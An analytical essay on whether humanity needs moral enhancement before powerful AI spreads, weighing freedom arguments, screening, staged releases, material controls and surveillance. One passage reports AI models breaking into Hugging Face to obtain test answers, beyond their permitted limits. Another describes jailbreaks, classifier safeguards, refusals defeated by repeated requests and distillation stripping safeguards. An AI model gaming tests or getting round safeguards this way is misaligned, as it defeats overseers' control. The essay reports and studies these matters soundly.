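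Zambrano is right about autonomy. People can campaign against a drug in their water, move away or at least allow for its effects when they make decisions, but only if they know it is there. If they don't know, and the drug makes them too trusting, they will not think of telling a doctor. The premise about public health is also doubtful. *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* discusses a hypothetical government that adds a drug similar to oxytocin to the water supply to reduce hostility between groups. It suggests there are good reasons not to count this as public health, even though the government would be using medical means to benefit everyone.

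A covert programme would also be very hard to keep secret. Suppose ten thousand chemists, engineers and officials have to know about it, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that it stays secret through the first year is less than one in 20,000. Once it was exposed, people would have good reason to distrust their tap water, their doctors and their government, and the next real vaccination campaign would suffer.

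### The freedom to do wrong

Harris objects to compulsion of any kind and to any treatment that makes wrongdoing impossible. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he writes that "there is no virtue in doing what you must." He takes his objection from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man strong enough to stand, "though free to fall". He thinks freedom consists in being able to know what is good and still fail to do it.

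Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even though causes fully determine what they do, then a drug is one more cause, and someone it leads to act well can be as free as anybody else. If people are free only because nothing fully determines what they do, then no drug can fully determine it either, and people who take one will keep some freedom. They add that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most virtuous people today, not like robots. An honest cashier may find it unthinkable to rob an elderly customer, but people don't consider her less free than a colleague who has to fight the temptation.

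This is a good answer for a treatment that makes people respond more strongly to real reasons, such as the customer's poverty. It is weaker for a drug that makes the cashier gentle with everyone, including a thief, because the drug rather than the situation would then explain her behavior.

Moral behaviour matters here as well as freedom. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that Harris still has to explain why the freedom to fall is worth more than having people behave morally. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia as saying that moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is. It also cites a sceptic, Bronstein, who questions whether moral perfection would be worth a large-scale loss of autonomy.

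### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) test the value of this freedom with a thought experiment. A computer monitors every human mind and can alter a person's thoughts within nanoseconds without his noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape. The would-be murderer then changes his mind or forgets the idea. The machine never interferes with petty theft, because its inventors think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only to prevent something worse.

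The machine blocks bad acts without improving anyone's motives, so it is not a moral enhancement. It is meant to isolate the question of whether people who would never commit murder lose anything when murder becomes impossible.

*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) says that such people still act freely, building on an argument by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a woman is enjoying a conversation and decides to stay in the room, not knowing that someone has locked the door. She stays freely even though she could not have left, because her reasons are the same as they would be if the door were open. If she had thought of trying the handle and decided not to, it would be odd to say that her freedom depended on a lock she had chosen not to check. In the same way, someone who decides to help a rival instead of killing him deserves full credit, because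 the machine played no part in the decision.

Harris replies with other cases. Suppose a government secretly cancels the passport of a man who is proud of it and reassured by it, but who never happens to travel. Harris thinks the government has still harmed him. Or suppose a dying woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers at her bedside, and the machine replaces them with sugar pills. She dies naturally and never finds out, but she has lost the power to choose when to die.

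Frankfurt's argument holds for responsibility. If the woman in the locked room ignored a neighbour's cries for help because she preferred to chat, we could blame her, although she could not have left. But the man with the useless passport has lost an option, and an option can matter even to someone who never uses it. The God Machine would take an option away from everyone, though people's good deeds would still have worth.

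How bad it is to lose an option depends on the option. The freedom to travel is very valuable, while any value in the freedom to torture a child is far outweighed by the harm to the child. Harris objects that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs such as tax evasion, and they cite Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should have to learn about good and evil if a child must suffer for it.

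The dying woman's painkillers are a harder case, because people disagree about whether suicide is wrong. The slave revolt in Saint-Domingue is harder still, because a machine that blocked all killing would have kept the rebels in slavery. Persson and Savulescu would permanently forbid only the killing and torture of innocent people who have not consented, but a slave-owner who helped write the rules would have considered himself innocent.

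The machine would also leave people unsure whether their restraint was their own. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* argues that people could no longer deservedly praise anyone, including themselves, for refraining from a terrible act. If a man finds that he no longer wants to kill his brother, neither of them can tell whether the man's conscience or the machine is responsible. That would be a real loss, but the brother would surely accept it to stay alive.

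### Who controls the controllers

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the machine's real danger is its power over people. He borrows fellow philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he pleases, but he is not free, because the master could stop him at any moment. A machine that can delete a murderous thought could also delete a wish to vote for the opposition. Sparrow concludes that it would take away people's freedom altogether, even if it never used its power on most of them.

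Sparrow sees the same inequality in real treatments that some people impose on others. A teacher who tells a boy not to steal has to be ready to explain why, and he may give an argument that changes her mind, whereas a doctor who gives him a drug needs only to check that it works. The contrast is somewhat less sharp in practice, since parents train toddlers with rewards and scoldings long before the children can argue. Sparrow does not object when people choose the treatment for themselves, such as by taking a pill to control their temper, because no one else has power over them.

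Harris makes a similar complaint, and Persson and Savulescu reply that laws also restrict everyone, yet citizens of a decent state are not slaves. They admit that the machine goes further, since people can break a law but could not defy the machine. An elected assembly could regularly review which acts the machine blocks. However, Persson and Savulescu would permanently forbid some acts and permanently permit others, and if members of the assembly were about to reclassify one of these acts, the machine would change their minds.

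This last detail undermines the reply. Citizens can live with a powerful police force because they can vote out the government that commands it. They would have no such protection from a machine that could alter its own supervisors' votes, however sensible its original rules were. Harris adds that a machine able to judge right and wrong would have to think for itself, and might reach monstrous conclusions. It might decide, for example, that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born without them.

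The thought experiment shows that people who are unable to do wrong can still act freely, but that they can be unfree if someone else controls what they are able to want. It applies less well to real drugs, because the machine leaves harmless people alone, whereas a drug in the water would affect all of them all the time.

### Too flawed to accept the cure?

Alexander Andersson argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed* that a worldwide programme faces a problem before any question of freedom arises, because some institution would have to design and run it. If people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, the institution's rules will reflect those deficiencies. Enhancing people before anyone writes the rules doesn't help, because somebody must supervise that too. If people are good enough to run the programme well, Andersson sees no need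 for it.

The ethicist Owen Schaefer replies that Andersson's argument would also rule out moral education, since flawed adults run the schools. He thinks Andersson has misunderstood the premise. People may usually make good decisions but occasionally fail catastrophically. They could use their generally reliable judgement to plan against those failures, as they do when they pass laws. Andersson answers that racism and global poverty are not occasional lapses, since a racist is usually racist every day.

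Schaefer's argument is stronger where the danger comes from rare attackers. In a country with a decent parliament, honest courts and ten murderers, the parliament could plan a programme for the murderers without any paradox. Andersson's argument is stronger for harms such as climate change, where the voters who would have to approve the remedy benefit from the problem. Even these voters may want help, though, and another commenter compares them to smokers who sincerely want to quit and buy nicotine patches.

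Sparrow also argues that any drug that reliably changed motives would let a dictator make his subjects docile, which is probably easier than making them good. He thinks moral enhancement would be too dangerous unless citizens were educated and respected each other's rights, in which case it would probably be unnecessary. But he hasn't shown that it would be unnecessary, because citizens who can resist a demagogue may still be unable to stop every lone attacker.

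A programme could also begin without a world authority. One of Andersson's commenters imagines that employers start to prefer enhanced police officers, doctors and teachers. Ambitious people then take the treatment to get a job, including many who think they are already moral enough, and people who haven't taken it begin to look suspicious. This would reach people whom an appeal to conscience would not persuade. But a further reply points out that employers may pay for loyalty rather than morality. A company that wanted to hide a failed safety test would not look for an engineer with a stronger conscience, and a lone attacker may not need a job at all.

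### Would the rest exploit them?

Voluntary enhancement could also be bad for the people who accept it. Suppose a fraudster gains £100 from each trusting customer and loses £50 each time a wary one reports him. If half his customers are trusting, he makes an average of £25 per customer. If a treatment raises that share to 90%, he makes £85. As more people become trusting, he earns more by cheating them and has less reason to take the treatment himself.

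Persson and Savulescu can reply that they want to strengthen the sense of justice as well as altruism. They accept that some anger may be necessary to make offenders change, if it is proportionate to the offence and aimed at the right person. A shopkeeper enhanced in this way would be generous to a customer short of money but would still report a fraudster. The reply is sound in principle, but the treatments tested so far don't produce this combination. Compassion training made people more generous without making them more willing to punish unfairness, and citalopram made volunteers more willing to accept unfair offers.

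The problem is worse for countries, because one that made its soldiers unwilling to kill might tempt an aggressive neighbour to invade. It could exempt the army, but then the people with the most dangerous weapons would go untreated. Rivals could agree to enhance their soldiers at the same pace, if each could check what the other was doing.

### Treating or excluding the dangerous few

If a small minority poses most of the danger, treating everyone seems wasteful. In the example of a hundred potential attackers among a million users, giving a perfect treatment to ninety of the potential attackers would cut the yearly risk from 63% to about 10%, the same reduction as giving it to 900,000 users chosen at random.

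Persson and Savulescu mention an existing treatment of this kind, drugs that suppress sex hormones, which can make a paedophile less likely to abuse children. They argue that the treatment does not reduce his freedom, because the law already forbids him to act on the desire it weakens, although it also deprives him of sexual enjoyment.

According to Sirgiovanni and Garasic's *The moral bioenhancement of psychopaths* (2020), Baccarini and Malatesti defend compulsory biomedical enhancement for people whom a standard checklist identifies as psychopaths. They try to justify it to the psychopath by reasons that follow from his own beliefs and preferences, even if he does not see that they do. For example, a man who hates prison but keeps committing crimes that send him there might have a selfish reason to accept treatment. This would not justify treating a psychopath who has never broken the law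 and enjoys his life. The argument also assumes that someone will find a treatment that works.

Dangerous people would also be hard to identify. Suppose a test detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless people, which would be remarkably accurate for a test of character. Among the million users, it would flag 90 of the hundred potential attackers and about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be dangerous. If everyone in the world took the test and 8,000 of them were would-be attackers, it would wrongly flag about 80 million people, and forcing drugs or brain surgery on so many innocent people would be an atrocity.

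The same test would work much better on people who seek great power. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020) that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of history's worst catastrophes, and that such people could do even more damage with advanced AI. They call for tests of malevolence that a clever liar cannot cheat, which institutions could use to screen candidates for positions such as head of government or chief executive.

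Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people who seek such posts are malevolent. The test would flag 45 of them and about ten of the others, so roughly four in five of the people flagged would be malevolent. A mistake would also do much less harm, since an innocent candidate would lose a chance at high office but keep control of her own brain. This approach addresses Amodei's fear that someone will use powerful AI to seize control better than it addresses the threat of a lone attacker, who does not apply for a post.

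People who want power would try to control the test. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with a form of schizophrenia whose supposed symptoms included a wish to reform society, and confined them in hospitals. Sparrow expects dictators to use a bogus science of moral enhancement to claim superiority, and such a science would be hard to refute because people disagree about what morality requires. He also fears that people with better scores would demand more votes than others.

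A president who appointed the examiners could disqualify every serious rival. A safer system would have several independent bodies run the test, let candidates challenge their results, and publish those results for voters to weigh instead of banning anyone automatically. But voters sometimes admire ruthlessness, and a ruler who already controls the courts and newspapers would not need to take the test.

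## Restricting access and building defences instead

A government that cannot find the hundred potential attackers among a million users could instead keep the dangerous tool away from most of those users. It could also make companies limit what the tool will do, stop more attackers before they strike, or reduce the damage when one succeeds. Wide access requires moral improvement only if no combination of these measures would make it safe enough.

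Several imperfect measures can together provide strong protection. Suppose again that a million users attempt one catastrophic attack a year on average. The table adds one measure at a time, using invented success rates.

| Measures in force | Successful attacks expected per year | Yearly chance of catastrophe | The same if half as many people try |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| AI models refuse 90% of attackers the help they need | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
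| Suppliers also turn away 80% of the rest | 0.02 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Police also stop half of those who remain | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

In the last row, halving the number of attackers would cut the risk over a century from about 63% to about 39%, so better motives still matter. But the first three measures cut the risk far more, without changing anyone's character. The calculation assumes that each measure works equally well on whoever got past the one before. In practice, someone clever enough to fool an AI model may also be good at fooling a supplier.

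### What AI models refuse to do

Amodei proposes three defences against biological attacks, beginning with guardrails that AI companies put on their own models. Anthropic trains its models never to help make weapons of mass destruction. Users can sometimes get round this training with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, so since mid-2025 Anthropic has also used classifiers to detect and block answers about biological weapons. Amodei says the classifiers have generally worked well against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

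The classifiers account for close to 5% of some models' running costs. When Amodei wrote, nothing required companies to keep them, so a company could save money by switching them off. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by doing so but everyone is worse off if they all do. A compassionate chief executive might keep paying for the classifiers, but she could lose customers to a cheaper rival. A law requiring both companies to use them would remove that pressure.

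Amodei's second defence is legislation. He would start with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and he thinks it may soon be time for a narrower law on biological weapons. He is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but makes a partial exception for preventing bioterrorism because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks.

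AI developers can withhold a great deal of help with hacking by having their models refuse risky requests. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* (2026) reports on an OpenAI test of risky hacking requests, such as bypassing a login. The company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards. A version that OpenAI trained for security work and offered only to approved customers completed 95%.

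The same refusals obstruct people who defend computer systems, because a defender often must show that an attack would work before she can prevent it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates from the leading models. Safeguards also do not always improve from one model to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission in November 2026 that its newest models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some tests, which led the company to adjust what the models refuse.

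### Releasing the strongest models in stages

Companies can also limit who can use a model. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after it reached what the company calls the "Critical" level of hacking ability. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* explains that a model at this level can, in the right circumstances, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

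*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported on 1 September that a broad release was coming soon but that only a limited group of testers would be able to use the model's full power. Two days later OpenAI gave Astra first to vetted organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Paying subscribers complained, and within hours of the release Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "messy rollout" and promised to get Astra to everyone as quickly as possible.

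OpenAI has since widened access in some ways and narrowed it in others. On 5 November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model went to selected customers in Daybreak's more restricted tier, with the rest of that tier to follow within weeks. The company also gave early access to Astra to individual researchers and more organisations. With GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, it planned to reduce refusals on hacking only for the smaller group it had approved for the restricted tier. Google and Anthropic now sort their users in similar ways.

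The purpose is to give defenders a head start. OpenAI says in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that it wants trusted defenders to have the strongest models before attackers use such abilities on a large scale. There is some evidence that this works. An early project with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has fixed many.

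Limits on release don't prevent accidents inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to get the answers to a test. One of the models had not been released. No user had asked for the attack, so kinder users would not have prevented it. OpenAI's remedy was technical. In a new test that surrounds the model with tempting but forbidden targets, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. When the researchers added safety instructions, they saw no violations.

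### How long the head start lasts

A company can restrict access only to its own models. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once the parameters are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often train away its refusals. Restricting access to a dangerous ability therefore works only until an open-weight model has the same ability.

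In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a closed model from November 2025.

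| Measurement | Ability | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with Astra's hacking ability by about March or April 2027. The gap may not hold, because progress in both open and closed models comes in jumps. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large advances closed models made in April 2026.

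Some evidence suggests a longer delay. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's average of four months, the true figure is nearly eight, which is still a short time to protect every hospital and power station.

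Open models also have weak safeguards and are cheap. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The model cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for a comparable closed model, on tasks that both always solved.

Restricted models can help open ones catch up. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, and the second model can acquire the first's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes new protections for a model's private reasoning, which is especially useful training material. In an internal test, attackers' success rate at extracting this reasoning fell from 54% against Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But paying customers must still be able to read the answers, and developers can train other models on those too.

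Suppose a company first gives a dangerous ability to 10,000 vetted users, each with a one in 100 million chance of misusing it per year. Six months later, an open model gives the same ability to a million people, each with a one in a million chance per year. The risk of at least one misuse is about 0.005% during the first six months and 63% over the following year. The restriction protects well while it lasts, but its long-term value depends on what defenders do in those six months. They could repair a browser in that time, but the first Covid vaccines were approved almost eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. AISI's tests covered only hacking, so they cannot show how long the delay would be in biology.

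Governments could extend the head start by forbidding companies to publish the most dangerous models, but the rule would have to cover every country with a capable developer. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models did not appear to cover open models.

### Controlling materials

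An attacker with perfect instructions for a biological weapon still needs physical materials. Checks on those materials have an advantage over refusals by AI models, because the checks work whichever model the attacker used.

Current restrictions on access have many gaps. Companies make genetic material to order, and Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. When he wrote in January 2026, no US federal law required suppliers to screen orders. He supports mandatory screening in addition to guardrails on AI.

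Screening has to be nearly universal to work. If only one supplier in ten were careless, an attacker who tried ten suppliers at random would have about a 65% chance of finding one. Suppliers could reduce that chance by telling each other about suspicious orders. Bostrom suggests going further and letting only a small number of closely monitored providers make genetic material. Laboratories that own machines for this would then have to give them up or accept inspection.

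### Defences that protect everyone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants society to favour technologies that make attacks less effective. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls this programme "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. It includes cleaner indoor air, earlier detection of epidemics, more secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He distrusts plans to make the world safe by putting a small group in charge.

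Air filters show the appeal of building defences. A filter in a school removes a virus from the air whether it came from a terrorist or a sick child. Nobody has to identify the terrorist, improve his morals or read his messages, and the school has fewer cases of flu even if no attack ever comes.

Amodei's third defence is similar. Besides early detection and faster vaccines, he wants air purification and better protective equipment. But he expects these defences to lag behind a spreading disease, so prevention would remain the main protection until they improve.

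In computing, work on defence can also help attackers, because a published security fix shows where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Mozilla's best protection is to deliver its fixes faster.

Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same Next Web article thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as criminal gangs can. His objection is persuasive for organisations with old equipment and few specialists, where help with defence would save the most lives.

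### Buying time by slowing down

Slower AI development would give people longer to build these defences, but it would only postpone the danger if nobody used the extra time. The slowdown would also have to include the developers who are behind. If the leading companies paused for six months while open models kept improving at their recent pace, the leaders' head start on hacking would almost disappear. However, some of the developers who are behind train their models on the leaders' outputs, a practice called distillation, so they might slow down as well.

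Buterin proposed an emergency brake in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). The large computers used for AI would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies. By withholding it, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Approval would cover every machine or none, so the bodies could not secretly keep their friends' computers running.

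A delay of that length could improve software security a lot and vaccines somewhat. It would do little for the public's moral character, since British abolitionists needed twenty years just to end the country's slave trade. People who favour a pause therefore have good reasons to use it to build defences first.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom suggests that if a technology let almost anyone destroy a city, one response would be preventive policing that stops practically every attempt. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer if someone seems to be building a weapon. He says a vulnerable world might need this, but acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse it.

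Such policing would have to be extraordinarily effective. If the world contains 8,000 would-be attackers, a system that stops 99.9% of them still misses eight. Staffing looks more manageable, because if the software wrongly reported each person once in ten years, it would produce about 2.2 million false alarms a day worldwide, and 44,000 officers could check them if each handled fifty a day. The greater difficulty is that the same officers could watch every journalist and opposition politician.

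Bostrom's other main remedy is effective global governance, meaning a reliable way for countries to settle disputes and enforce common rules. Policing in one country does little good if a neighbouring country shelters attackers, and no national police force can stop two governments from racing to build weapons.

Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without becoming kinder. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both backed a treaty to stop more states from getting them, while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. This weakens the claim that people must become more moral before powerful technology can spread safely, but AI is harder to contain. A bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can track, whereas anyone with enough storage can copy an open model.

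Persson and Savulescu treat surveillance and moral enhancement as compatible. They argue that liberal democracies may have to give up some privacy to protect themselves from terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. This is reasonable if the intrusion is limited and prevents attacks. Inspecting orders for dangerous genetic material invades the privacy of a few laboratories, while recording all conversations in people's homes would destroy much of what the police are supposed to protect.

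### The people in charge

People run all of these measures, which gives supporters of moral enhancement their best argument. An employee decides which researchers count as trusted defenders, and an official decides whose messages to read. Restricting a technology reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but gives those who still have access more power over everyone else.

Suppose a worldwide surveillance system removes the danger from a million strangers, but each of the twenty officials who control it has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of helping to turn it into a dictatorship. If any one of them could succeed alone, the yearly risk of dictatorship would be about 2%, and the risk over fifty years would be 63%.

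Amodei also argues that ordinary people's consciences restrain dictators, who today need soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders. Those people are often unwilling to go beyond a certain point, but an AI system that did their work might have no such limit. Automating surveillance to protect the public from murderers could therefore remove one of the public's main protections against its rulers.

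Dividing power can reduce the risk of misuse more than improving the character of the people in charge, though better character would help, and screening candidates for malevolence might keep out some of the worst. If three separate bodies had to agree before anyone could misuse the system, and each had an independent 2% chance of agreeing in a given year, the yearly risk would fall to eight in a million. Improving the original twenty people enough to halve the risk would only bring it down to 1%.

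The three bodies would not be fully independent, since the same panic could sway them all or the same political party could control them. Divided power also depends to some extent on character. A court can order an official to stop reading private messages, but someone in the official's department has to obey the order or report that the official didn't. Institutions need enough honest people to work, though not everyone has to be honest, and they can make honesty easier by protecting those who speak up.

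The argument about the people in charge therefore supports moral improvement for a fairly small group much better than it supports improving all of humanity. Employers can select, train and dismiss a few thousand engineers, inspectors and officials. An AI adviser or long cooperation with a rival's staff might also influence these people, since they have not set out to do harm. A general programme would have to reach billions and would still miss many of the attackers.

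The wider public and rival governments need patience and a willingness to compromise, which is much less demanding than universal compassion. Voters have to accept some of the cost of safeguards, and subscribers have to tolerate waiting for a new model. Rival governments have to accept their differences enough to make and keep agreements.

What remains of the prerequisite claim is that restricting access requires good institutions first. Before a government or company controls who may use powerful AI, other people must be able to inspect and overrule its decisions and remove those who abuse their position. Making the people in charge more compassionate would be a poor substitute, because without these checks nobody else could correct them if the improvement failed.
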